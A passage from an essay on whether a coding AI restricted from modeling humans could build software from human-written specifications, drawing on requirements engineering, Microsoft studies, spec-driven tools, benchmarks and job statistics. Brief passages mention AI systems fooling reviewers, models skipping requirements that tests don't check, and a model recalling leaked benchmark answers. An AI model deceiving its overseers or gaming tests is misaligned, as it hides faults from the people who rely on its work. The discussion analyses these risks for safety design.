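The designers also needed scenarios of how people would actually use the system, but customers seldom passed them on. Martine Devos, commenting on the same wiki page, suggested some reasons. Users may not know the scenarios themselves, or they may keep quiet about informal workarounds they use alongside the official procedures. It may not even be clear whether "the user" is a manager or the employee who deals with customers. Getting the missing scenarios requires a model of the people involved, because someone has to suspect that the official account is incomplete and work out why a person might be reluctant to correct it.

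The study has limits. Its interviews record what people believe went wrong, and Curtis and his colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects with better-informed staff. Five-year military projects from the 1980s differ greatly from a ticket about overdue invoices. The study is also hard to apply to the question of restricted AI because "application knowledge" covers both how a radar behaves and how its operators behave, and only the second involves minds.

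### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who both worked on the theory of software requirements, provided a way to separate them in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Their formula is:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that someone wants to be true in the world once the software is in use. S is the specification, and K is domain knowledge, the relevant facts about the software's surroundings. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The specification may refer only to things the software can detect or control, so K has to connect those things to what the customer cares about.

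Jackson's best-known example is the software that controls reverse thrust on an aircraft. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing and is dangerous in the air, so R is that the pilot can use it exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The software cannot detect a runway. It receives pulses from sensors on the wheels. The engineers therefore specify that the software must allow reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrive, and they rely on two pieces of domain knowledge: pulses arrive exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. This gives a chain:

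reverse thrust allowed ⇔ pulses arriving ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ plane moving on the runway

The first link is S, the other two are K, and together they entail R. But the last link can be false on a wet runway, where a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. No pulses arrive, so the software blocks reverse thrust when the pilot needs it. Jackson's example simplifies a 1993 accident in Warsaw in which an Airbus A320 overran a wet runway. Neither a tester nor a proof checker would find an error by comparing the program with S. The engineers' mistake is about how tires behave on water, so a restricted coding AI that knew enough physics could catch it.

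Suppose the wholesaler in the invoice ticket wants the export for phoning late payers. R is that every customer who is more than thirty days late gets a call and nobody else does. S is that the export lists exactly the invoices whose records show an unpaid balance more than thirty days after the due date. To get from S to R, the programmer again needs to know that the records show a balance exactly when the customer still owes the money, and that branch heads will phone everyone on the list and nobody else.

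Now suppose the clerks enter payments only on Fridays. A customer who paid on Monday may get a call on Wednesday demanding the money. After a few of these calls, branch heads stop trusting the list and skip the customers they have known for years. The program still meets S, but some late payers no longer get a call.

The delay in entering payments is easy to state, and an AI could even find it by comparing the dates on bank statements with the dates in the records, much as it could learn a sensor's lag. It is harder to predict that the branch heads will find the calls embarrassing, blame the list and quietly work around it. Once someone has predicted that, the remedy may be simple, such as a column that shows when a clerk last updated each account, and a programmer without human models could add it. So only some domain knowledge requires human models, and the division doesn't match the one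 between technical and commercial software.

### Organizations as distinct from users

Organizations also affect software in ways that have little to do with what any user wants. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in *How do committees invent?* (1968) that an organization that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. If a company gives its sales and finance departments separate programming teams that rarely talk, it will probably end up with two customer lists that don't match, even if nobody wants that. Conway reasoned that any way of organizing a design team rules out some designs, because the people who would need to talk to produce them have no channel for doing so.

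Conway says the Harvard Business Review rejected his article because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it instead, and Brooks later named the thesis "Conway's law". According to Softpanorama, a website that reprints the article, research done decades later at Harvard Business School found that distributed teams tend to develop more modular products, as Conway's law would suggest.

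The best-known test of whether organizational structure affects quality used Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether facts about Microsoft's organization could predict which of Vista's binaries (compiled files such as programs and libraries) would fail after release. Three of their eight measures were counts for each binary: current engineers who had changed it, engineers who had changed it and since left the company, and total edits.

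The other five measures concerned ownership. For each binary, the researchers found the lowest manager whose staff had made more than 75 percent of the edits and recorded that manager's level in the hierarchy. They also measured the size of the manager's group relative to the surrounding organization, the share of the binary's engineers who belonged to the group, the share of edits that came from the owning organization, and the number of organizations that had each made more than a tenth of the edits. In their invented example, 32 engineers edited a file 250 times, and one group of seven made 190 of those edits, or 76 percent. They expected the file to benefit from having a clear owner low in the hierarchy but to suffer from having so many engineers, because 32 people form 496 pairs who might need to talk to each other.

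Nagappan and his colleagues compared predictions from these measures with predictions from more common ones. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that a method flagged.

| Basis for the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
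| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code the tests exercise | 83.8% | 54.4% |

The organizational measures did best on both counts, though their lead over the amount of changed code was modest, partly because the two overlap. The number of edits is one of the organizational measures. The study covers only one product from one company, and prediction doesn't establish cause. A component may attract more engineers and more edits because it is difficult, and then fail for the same reason.

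In a companion study, *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista components developed in one place with those developed across several. They found little difference in failures, and even less once they allowed for the number of developers, so distance alone evidently mattered less than many managers had assumed.

Nagappan and colleagues took the Vista study's measures from the record of edits and Microsoft's organization chart, without needing to know what any engineer believed or wanted. Their explanations did involve people, who might misunderstand each other or leave without passing on the reasons for a bug fix, but the prediction worked without representing any of this. That is the study's most useful feature for a restricted coding AI, which could use the same records to find risky code, or to identify the team whose approval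 a change needs, without modeling people. It would have much more trouble working out that two teams keep separate customer lists because their managers don't get along, and that neither will accept a merged one.

### Who has to understand the people

Brooks and Curtis give good reasons to think that somebody on a software project must understand the people it is for, but it doesn't follow that the programmer must. In Zave and Jackson's formula, someone needs the domain knowledge K to get from the requirement to a specification S that will satisfy it, but a programmer who builds to S doesn't need K. If an analyst foresees how the branch heads will react and adds the column to the specification, the programmer doesn't have to think about the branch heads.

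Real projects already divide the work in roughly this way. On the projects that Curtis and his colleagues studied, one or two senior engineers often understood the application while many of their teammates did not. *The Role of Domain Knowledge and Cross-Functional Communication in Socio-Technical Coordination*, a study of two other projects, likewise found that "boundary spanners", the team members who connect people in different roles, had extensive domain knowledge and held key positions.

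Someone who thinks programmers need to understand users and organizations themselves can reply that Curtis and his colleagues reported the thin spread of knowledge as a problem, so the division of labor existed but worked badly. But it's unclear from their interviews whether the projects suffered because ordinary programmers didn't understand the application or because the few who did had no time to specify it properly. And even the worst-informed programmer on those projects could read a colleague's memo and guess what the writer meant, as could every other programmer in the evidence from human teams.

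Writing the knowledge down is also harder than the formula makes it look. On Johnson's wiki page, the programmer Ron Jeffries objected to having domain experts write formal models of their field for programmers to use. He considered such a model an untestable program written by someone who can't program, and he wanted the experts to talk to the developers instead. Another comment pointed out that a general asked to spend time with the developers will say no.

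The strongest reason for programmers to understand people is that some questions appear only when somebody starts writing the code. While building the export, a programmer may discover that the wholesaler stores credit notes, which record money it owes to customers, as invoices with a negative balance. Nobody mentioned credit notes, and the specification asks for invoices with an "unpaid balance". A programmer who knows that the list is for chasing debts will leave them out. One who doesn't may only check that the balance isn't zero, and a branch head will then phone a customer to demand money that the wholesaler owes the customer.

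## The case for people writing the specification and the AI building to it

A programmer who finds credit notes among the invoices can ask someone at the wholesaler whether branch heads want to see them, rather than guess. A restricted coding AI could ask too. On this view, a person who understands the users and the organization writes the specification and answers questions about it, and the AI only has to build what the specification describes.

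According to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models*, this arrangement works only if people alone, or a system that doesn't model people, can turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this to be hard. They didn't see how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling humans, and people usually leave things they care about out of an explicit objective. But Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind tasks as large as a city's transit system. A change to an invoicing program is much smaller, and companies already employ people to write down what such changes should do.

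### Product managers, analysts and contractors

In many software companies, product managers decide what to build and programmers decide how. Larger projects may also employ requirements engineers or business analysts, who interview staff, settle conflicts between departments and write down the requirements. When a company hires an outside developer, the contract often includes a description of the work and acceptance tests, and the company pays once the software passes them.

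An analyst at the wholesaler could turn the one-line ticket about overdue invoices into this:

> The export lists every invoice with a balance above zero and a due date more than 30 days before today, except invoices marked "disputed". A user with the role "branch head" gets only the invoices from their own branch. The columns are customer name, phone number, invoice number, due date, balance, and the date on which a clerk last updated the account.

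An AI could build this without modeling what anyone wants. The analyst's knowledge of the branch heads appears in the specification only as the last column. The rule about balances also excludes credit notes, although the AI has no information about why anyone would want that.

Outsourcing gives some idea of how well programmers who don't know the client can work from a specification. In 2008 Jens Dibbern, Jessica Winkler and Armin Heinzl reported on six software projects that a large German financial company had sent to contractors in India. Wages were lower, but the client had extra costs because it had to specify the requirements in more detail, pass on knowledge, check the work and coordinate the two sides. These costs were substantially higher when a project depended on the client's particular processes and systems than when general knowledge was enough. Contractors who had worked for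 the company before needed less help, but their experience didn't remove the whole difference in cost.

Six projects at one company are a small sample, but the pattern fits the Vista study by Bird and colleagues, in which distance between teams made little difference to failures when all the teams worked for Microsoft. Ignorance of the client's business may therefore be a bigger problem than distance. The Indian contractors could also infer what a document left out, so a restricted coding AI would probably need even more explicit instructions than they did. On the other hand, staff turnover raised the German company's costs, and using an AI would avoid the loss of project knowledge that occurs when people resign.

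### Kiro and Spec Kit

Coding agents have renewed interest in writing the specification first. When a developer gives an agent instructions in a chat, colleagues can't review them later and the next agent can't read them, so developers who practice "spec-driven development" put them in a file instead. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counted 470,795 such files in 73,030 public GitHub projects. Developers or their agents added nearly all of them in 2025 or later.

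Amazon's Kiro is one of the simpler tools. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) describes how the developer types a request and Kiro produces three documents in turn. The requirements document contains "user stories", which name a kind of user and what that user wants, each with acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then". For the wholesaler, one criterion might be "given an unpaid invoice due on 1 March, when a branch head runs the export on 5 April, then the file contains that invoice". The design document covers matters such as data structure, error handling and tests. The third document lists tasks, each referring to numbered requirements. The developer can run the tasks one at a time and review the changes after each.

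GitHub's Spec Kit adds an initial step in which the developer writes a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change. The developer then runs commands that produce a specification, a plan and a task list. Spec Kit fills in templates at each stage, and its checklists mark questions the developer still has to answer and places where the plan breaks the constitution. But an AI interprets the checklists, so it may not follow them.

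A restricted coding AI could use the acceptance criteria that these tools produce, since they mostly describe inputs and outputs. A user story describes a person and often that person's reasons, which is the information the AI is meant to work without. A developer could keep the stories for colleagues and give the AI only the criteria, but the AI would then have no information about cases the criteria don't cover.

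Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that she never finished it, and she thought she could have built the feature in the same time with ordinary AI assistance. She concluded, "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files." The agents also failed to follow the documents. In one case, Spec Kit's research notes described classes (units of code) that already existed, but the agent mistook the notes for a new specification and wrote the classes again.

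She was the only person in her trial, and both tools have had a year to improve. Agarwal and colleagues offer broader evidence from 21 interviews, discussions on Reddit and 266 active projects. Developers reported that agents behaved more reliably with specifications but that planning and review took more effort. They used specifications mainly for new features. Everyone interviewed had chosen to use the method, and eight of the 21 had built tools for it, so the reports of better behavior may be too favorable. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers, but that wasn't a controlled experiment either.

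Agarwal and colleagues also found that many developers put implementation details in specifications meant to record intent. Those details may help the agent, but they go out of date as the code changes. Some tools avoid the problem by treating specifications as temporary. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which proposes a rival tool, Kiro's users delete the specification once the feature ships, and Spec Kit uses a separate branch for each change. The next programmer then has only the code, which rarely records why the wholesaler wanted a column showing when a clerk last updated the account.

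### The price of precision

seL4 shows what it can cost to specify a program exactly and then prove that it meets the specification. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers in Australia reported in 2009 that the top-level specification had taken about four person-months, and the design and programming a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

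These figures are less discouraging for the division of labor than they look, because the proof took by far the most effort, and a coding AI would take over that work, as language models already do for small programs. The specification, which people would still have to write, took a small fraction of the effort. But a kernel's users are mostly other programs, and seL4's designers could decide for themselves what it should do. An analyst at the wholesaler has to find out what the software should do from branch heads, clerks and the finance department, who may disagree.

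Their answers will also change. Capers Jones, a consultant who collected figures from software companies for decades, estimated that requirements grow by roughly two percent a month once a project is under way. At that rate, a year-long project ends with about a quarter more requirements than it started with. His figures are old and outsiders cannot check the data behind them, but Lehman and Brooks also expected users to ask for changes once they saw the software working. Making changes takes a lot of work when the code has been proved to meet its specification. One modification to seL4 affected less than five percent of the code but took about another person-year of proof work.

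Fast coding agents reduce this problem. If the AI builds the export in an afternoon, the wholesaler has little time to change its mind before delivery, and its staff can try the result and ask for a new version the next day. The analyst's work then becomes the slow part, because each new version needs a revised specification, and someone has to check that the revision doesn't contradict the old one.

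### Too little detail and too much

Even carefully written task descriptions can leave gaps. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined several collections of programming tasks that researchers use to test coding agents. For one collection, DeepSWE, the creators had written 113 tasks from scratch and reviewed the descriptions, but *TESTJACK* still classed 29 of the descriptions, or 26 percent, as underspecified.

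Yao and colleagues' system starts with programs that have passed a task's official tests. An AI agent reads the task description, writes more tests for things the programs may have missed, and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. A second agent rejects tests that demand something the description doesn't ask for. If a remaining test checks behavior that the description never states and that most of the models skipped, the researchers blame the description rather than the programs.

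One of the 29 tasks concerns a scrolling log window. The description calls for a flag showing whether the window is following the newest entries, but it doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets the flag to false in that case. All 30 programs that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true, because an empty window is already at its end. In another task, a monitor reports that a service has recovered after two successful checks in a row. The reference solution resets its count of successes before reporting, so it reports zero, while all seven programs reported two. One sentence and an example in each description would have made the intended behavior clear.

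General models wrote these programs, and their ability to model people wasn't enough to identify which reading the author intended. A restricted coding AI might have done no worse in these two cases. The figure of 29 may also be too high. Yao and colleagues warn that models sometimes recognize a requirement and skip it anyway, since their training rewards only behavior that the tests check.

Other gaps would be wider for a restricted AI. People leave out whatever they expect any reader to fill in, and Yao and colleagues express the danger as a difference between two sets:

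Δ = A \ R

A is the behavior the author considers implied, R is the part of it that a reader can infer, and Δ is the rest of A. The size of Δ therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. Yao and colleagues used general models as the readers when they counted 29 tasks. A model that couldn't reason about what an author probably meant would infer less from the same descriptions, so R would shrink, Δ would grow, and the analyst would have to write more to get the same program.

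Acceptance tests don't close these gaps reliably. Across five collections, Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 (34 percent) of 4,487 programs that passed the official tests violated a requirement that the description stated or that most models could infer. One program was supposed to make a music server store the locations of album covers. It collected the file names but never created the database column to hold them, and it passed because the official test checked only whether it collected the names. A client who had agreed to pay once the program passed the tests would have paid for a feature that didn't work.

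A specification writer can avoid gaps by adding detail, but enough detail gives the AI the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection based on real software changes. Some tests in such collections require a new function to have a name that is missing from the task description, so a correct program can fail for using a different name. The researchers added increasing amounts of information to the descriptions and measured how many tasks the AI model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved.

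| Information added to the description | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Names of the functions and other elements that the code and tests share | 22.1% |
| Names plus types, file locations and the form of each function's inputs | 29.4% |
| All of that plus descriptions of behavior | 72.1% |

For one task, the shorter hint gave the name of a function that detects a computer's language settings, the file it belongs in and its inputs. The full hint was 13 times as long and also named the command the function should run, the settings it should prefer and the error it should raise. A language model wrote these descriptions after seeing the reference solution, and another judged that they disclosed much more of the solution than the names and locations did.

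The experiment ran each task only once per condition, and the large gain wasn't consistent. In a separate comparison that laid out the hints differently, behavioral descriptions did not help DeepSeek, and a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Luna, solved fewer tasks with them than with the shorter hint. Still, the jump to 72 percent shows how an AI can look capable because someone has already done part of its job. That is a flaw in a test of coding ability. A paying client may not mind, but still has to pay the person who worked out which command to run. If an analyst has to settle most of the program's behavior in advance, the restricted coding AI does only the remaining work.

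### Questions that separate candidate programs

The AI could ask about gaps in the specification as it finds them, so that the analyst doesn't have to foresee everything. It can do this without modeling the analyst. It generates many programs that fit the specification, then searches for an input on which they produce different outputs. Program synthesis researchers call this a distinguishing input. The AI shows the client the input and the competing outputs, asks which output is right, and discards every program that gives a different one. It repeats this until it can't find an input on which the remaining programs differ.

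Suppose the wholesaler's ticket leaves ten yes-or-no choices open, such as whether disputed invoices count and whether there is a grace period. These choices allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different programs. The AI might ask whether to export an undisputed invoice that is one day late. The 512 programs without a grace period would export it and the other 512 would not, so either answer eliminates half the programs. If every question does this, one program remains after ten questions. In this ideal case, *N* candidates take log₂ *N* questions, so a million need about 20. If each question eliminated only one program, 1,024 candidates would take 1,023 questions.

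The client only has to judge examples and never has to state a rule, which Brooks thought clients could seldom do. The AI can treat each judgment as a fact about the required output, just as it would treat a sample invoice attached to the ticket. It doesn't need to know why a branch head would leave an invoice out.

The method fails when the program the client wants isn't among the candidates. Suppose the wholesaler wants to leave out customers whose accounts no clerk has updated since their due date, but none of the 1,024 programs checks the date of the last update. Each of the ten questions still halves the candidates, leaving one program that matches all the client's answers but will list customers who have already paid. Because perfect halving always leaves one program, the result gives no sign that the right one was missing. With questions that don't split the candidates evenly, the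 client may give an answer that no candidate matches, and then the AI can tell that it needs more candidates.

The quality of the questions depends on where the candidates come from. If the AI had drawn its candidates from the 30 log-window programs that Yao and colleagues examined, every one would have set the disputed flag to true, so the AI would have found no disagreement about the flag and asked nothing. A restricted coding AI could instead build candidates mechanically, by combining every condition the data allows. These would include rules based on the date of the last update, but also a rule that exports only odd-numbered invoices. A general model ignores the odd-number rule partly because it has information about what businesses tend to want. Without that information, a restricted AI needs someone to supply a list of plausible conditions, or it must ask many more questions.

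### Training agents to ask better questions

Current coding agents ask questions in ordinary language, with mixed results. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three vague versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one without the goal, one without technical conditions and one with a loose term in place of an exact one. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to write code without asking anything, it solved 89 percent of the clear problems and 9 percent of the vague ones. It did worst on the versions with loose terms, solving 7 percent.

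Li and colleagues then let 11 coding agents talk with a simulated user before writing code. The simulated user was a script that matched questions to prepared answers. A question about sorting, for example, returned an instruction to sort in descending order. GPT5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing conditions, each after an average of 1.5 exchanges. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, recovered only 40 percent. Real clients are less dependable than a script, but the results suggest that an agent can get much of a missing specification from a script, which has no mind to model.

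Clients also have limited patience. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask fewer, more useful questions about bug reports from which they had removed information. The training gave equal weight to whether the report left a question unanswered, whether the question was specific to that report, whether the user could probably answer it, and whether it sought information that tends to help an agent fix the bug. Error messages and other details of the failure appeared to help most.

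A separate coding agent then attempted 250 of the incomplete reports, with these results:

| Help given to the coding agent | Tasks solved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5's questions and the answers to them | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI's questions and the answers to them | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The complete bug report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three tasks, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With three questions, the agent recovered three-quarters of what it had lost to missing information. GPT-5 played the user in these tests and answered from the complete report, but a real user might not know the answer or might get it wrong.

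When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for questions that users could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. This is a problem for a restricted coding AI, because an expectation about what users know is a human model in the wide sense. But CLARITI's model is a crude one that covers what people who report bugs can usually supply, whereas ToM-SWE uses a separate agent to model each user. Developers might even be able to replace CLARITI's model with a few written rules. For a bug that put unwanted spaces in PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions, while GPT-5 also asked about spacing inside an intermediate file that few users ever open. A written rule such as "ask only for things the user can copy from the screen" would produce much of this difference without the AI having to learn it from people.

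### A general AI as the specification writer

An obvious objection to this division of labor is that clients won't write the specifications themselves. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a developer can now draft one in minutes by talking with the agent that will implement it. In Böckeler's trial, Kiro wrote all 16 acceptance criteria. A client of a restricted coding AI could likewise ask a general AI to interview the branch heads and draft the specification. The combined system would again contain models of humans, which Kumar and Garrabrant's condition rules out.

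A defender can reply that the more powerful system would still lack models of users and organizations. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument is about a system that searches for good designs and has a model of the people judging them. Suppose a general AI no more capable than those already on the market writes the specification, and a much stronger restricted AI builds to it. The stronger system would search through far more designs, but it couldn't choose the ones most likely to fool the reviewer. The general AI could fool people, but clients already run that risk when they use one to write code. The client could also check the specification, which in the wholesaler's case is a single paragraph.

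The reply depends on the client checking the specification. A general AI can write one that looks right to a busy manager but is wrong, and then the problem with the transit design has only moved from the program to its description. Unlike Böckeler, a branch head can't fall back on reviewing the code.

The two systems also have to remain separate. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who designed them, and a restricted AI that read thousands of user stories would learn much more. Giving it only the acceptance criteria would reduce what it learns. Developers would also have to watch how the finished program is presented to the client. If the general AI explains it, the client would again be judging the work through a system that can predict what they will find convincing.

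The reply also depends on the restricted AI being the better engineer. A general AI that can find out what the wholesaler needs and write it down exactly can probably write the export too. The wholesaler would have little reason to pay for a second system unless that system built something the first couldn't, or built the export much more cheaply.

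## How much paid software work arrives with a usable specification

Hiring an analyst to write a specification costs money, so the market for a restricted coding AI depends partly on how many jobs already come with a description good enough to build from. Nobody has counted these jobs, because companies keep their tickets private and a ticket seldom records how much the programmer had to find out before starting. But researchers have measured several related things, including how clear developers find real requests, why old programs need changing, and how developers spend their week.

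The readers in these studies were people, who could fill gaps in a description as the German company's contractors did. A restricted coding AI would be less able to do this, so the figures are more likely to be too high for it than too low.

### Developers' ratings of 1,699 issue reports

The closest thing to a direct count comes from a quality check on SWE-bench, a collection of tasks for testing coding agents. Each task began as an issue, a written report of a fault or request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer resolved the issue, and the project accepted the new code along with tests for it. An agent receives the issue and the old code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see.

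In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with experience in Python judged 1,699 of these tasks, after passing a trial and getting time to learn the projects. Three developers separately rated each report from 0, when it was clear what a solution required, to 3, and OpenAI kept the highest rating. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the report was too vague for a fair test. By that rule, 38.3 percent of the reports were underspecified.

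One of the clear reports concerned SymPy, a program for algebra. The report included the error message and an expression that made the program crash, (2*x)/(x-1). A programmer can reproduce the crash and check whether a change has fixed it.

A report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, was much harder to act on. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" and then ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably make the setting work or remove it. After discussion, the maintainers decided to keep it for a few more versions, with a warning that it did nothing and would be removed. The test checks for the exact wording of that warning. A good model of the user wouldn't have revealed the wording, because the decision belonged to the maintainers, but a restricted coding AI could have asked them.

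OpenAI kept the harshest of three developers' ratings for each report, which raises the share counted as underspecified. Between one and three developers objected to each of those reports, so the average developer objected to between 12.8 percent (38.3 divided by three) and 38.3 percent of all reports and found the other 62 to 87 percent good enough. OpenAI itself thought its filter was probably overzealous. The harsh rule is still the better guide for a restricted coding AI, because when one experienced developer in three can't tell from a report what needs to be done, the other two may have guessed what its writer wanted.

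The sample also favors clear reports. It contains only issues that somebody later fixed and tested, so it leaves out complaints too vague to act on. Most people who report faults in Python libraries are programmers, who know what a useful report looks like, unlike branch heads at a wholesaler. The tasks were also small, and the developers estimated that an experienced engineer would finish 78 percent of them in under an hour. However, the developers had to judge each report without questioning its writer, which a company's own programmer can usually do.

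OpenAI kept 500 of the clearer tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark of coding ability, but has since stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, and that many of the tests rejected correct programs. These faults make the scores unreliable, but they don't affect the developers' opinions of the reports, which are still real requests for software changes.

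The later audit suggests that the developers missed some gaps. Engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. In 26 of them (18.8 percent), the tests checked for something the description never mentioned. One description covered a single fault in a SymPy function, while the tests covered three faults that the original programmer had fixed together. The 138 tasks were hard cases, not a random sample. But Yao and colleagues also found gaps in about a quarter of the newly written DeepSWE descriptions, so careful reading evidently doesn't catch every gap.

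The audit gives another reason for caution about general coding AIs, which can appear to have worked out what somebody wanted when they have actually remembered what that person did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the information given. The tests for one task required a setting named "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes.

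### Repairs, adaptations and users' requests

Issue reports in open-source libraries are a narrow sample of the changes that companies pay for. A survey that Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson published in 1980 gives a broader picture of maintenance, where most of the money goes. They asked managers at 487 data-processing departments how their maintenance effort was divided. About 42 percent went to enhancements that users had asked for, about 22 percent to fixing faults, and a little under a quarter to adapting programs to new data, hardware or system software. The rest went to work such as documentation and making programs run faster.

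Adaptation often comes with a nearly complete specification, as Google's move to 64-bit identifiers did. A fault has one too when everyone agrees what the right output would have been. Programmers are most likely to have to find out what somebody meant when they handle users' requests, which resemble the ticket about overdue invoices. But the 42 percent figure measures who asked for a change, not how clearly they asked. Many users wanted a new report or more data in an old one, and a request to add the customer's phone number to a list may need no interpretation.

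Lientz and Swanson also had the managers rate a list of possible problems, then grouped the ratings statistically into six factors. One factor, "user knowledge", covers problems such as users not understanding the system they are asking to change. It accounted for about 60 percent of the variation that the ratings had in common. This result fits Brooks's remark that clients do not know what they want, though the managers may have been too ready to blame users.

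John Nosek and Prashant Palvia repeated the survey about ten years later and found that the managers' problems had hardly changed. In 2003, Stephen Schach and colleagues got a different result by classifying the recorded changes to Linux, GCC and a commercial real-time product rather than asking managers. More than half the changes were corrections, roughly three times the share in an early survey by Lientz, Swanson and a colleague. Both results could be right, because Schach and his colleagues counted a one-line repair the same as a feature that took a month, while the managers were estimating effort. Linux and GCC are also used mainly by other programmers and have no sales department requesting new reports.

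### The developer's working week

Maintenance records don't show how much time developers spend carrying out a request once it is clear. Microsoft has surveyed its developers about this for many years, and in 2019 André Meyer and colleagues reported on 5,971 responses to one survey. Developers spent about 15 percent of a working day writing code, 14 percent fixing bugs and 8 percent testing. They spent another 15 percent in meetings and only about 4 percent working on specifications.

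*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much smaller survey, asked 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Communication and meetings took about 12 percent of their time, coding about 11 percent, debugging about 9 percent, designing systems about 6 percent and reviewing colleagues' code about 5 percent. The developers said they would ideally spend about 20 percent of their time on coding and 15 percent on design.

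Only 8 percent of the 6,000 developers invited to take the survey finished it, and Microsoft was pushing to improve security at the time, which may have changed how they spent their week. The survey ran in June and July 2024, before agents that edit whole projects came into wide use in 2025, so many developers no longer spend their week the way it describes.

Neither survey measured how much time developers spend finding out what people want. The 2024 list of activities has no entry for it. A call with the wholesaler's finance director would probably count as communication, but so would a meeting about holiday cover. A developer who came across the credit notes while coding and stopped to work out whether they belonged in the export would still have reported that time as coding. Developers probably reported some of the work of finishing specifications under other activities, so the 4 percent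 that Meyer and colleagues found for specifications doesn't mean that the specifications were nearly finished when the developers got them.

The surveys are more useful for showing how little of the week developers spend building software. Coding and debugging took about a fifth of their time in 2024, and coding, bug fixing and testing took 37 percent in the earlier survey. Even if every task had arrived perfectly specified, an AI that only built to specifications would have replaced well under half of these developers' work.

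### Programmers and developers in American job statistics

American statistics divide the people who make software into two main occupations, roughly according to whether they build to somebody else's design. Computer programmers' duties include to "work from specifications drawn up by software and web developers or other individuals," according to MyFuture, a careers website. Software developers have a wider job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, they analyze users' needs, design software to meet them and may begin by asking how the customer plans to use it. Some write the code themselves, but the bureau doesn't consider coding their main responsibility.

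The figures for programmers' jobs and prospects come from an older edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs | −6% (2024 to 2034) | +10% (2025 to 2035) |

On these numbers, programmers hold about 7 percent of the jobs in the two occupations. Because they earn less, they receive about 5 percent of the pay, if we treat each occupation's median pay as its average. If job titles reliably showed who works from a specification, very little paid software work would arrive with one.

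Job titles aren't that reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that programmers' and developers' jobs overlap in some businesses, where programmers may have to design programs too. Government surveys also produce different counts of programmers. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from a household survey, puts the number of full-time programmers at 352,000 in 2025. Wagedex, a website that republishes wage data from employers, gives 92,230. Some people probably call themselves programmers when their employers call them something else. Even if we compare the household figure with the same 1.7 million developers, programmers make up only about 17 percent of the two groups combined.

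More importantly, many software developers build to specifications for part of the week. The bureau would probably now count most of the engineers on Curtis's large projects as developers, including those who built to a senior colleague's design. So the count of programmers is more useful as a rough minimum for how much work arrives with a specification.

Programming, the narrower job, has long been shrinking. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, over 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom, and about half that peak number by 2025. Much of the fall came before language models could write useful code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to automate more of the repetitive work and developers to take over some of the more skilled tasks. This division would suit a restricted coding AI, which could do work that employers already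 treat as separable, but other tools already do some of the easiest work.

Projected growth in developer employment is weak evidence that companies will keep paying people to understand users. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at about its historical rate. The bureau says it has no data to estimate how AI will affect productivity in different industries, and that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster.

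### Prices in SWE-Lancer

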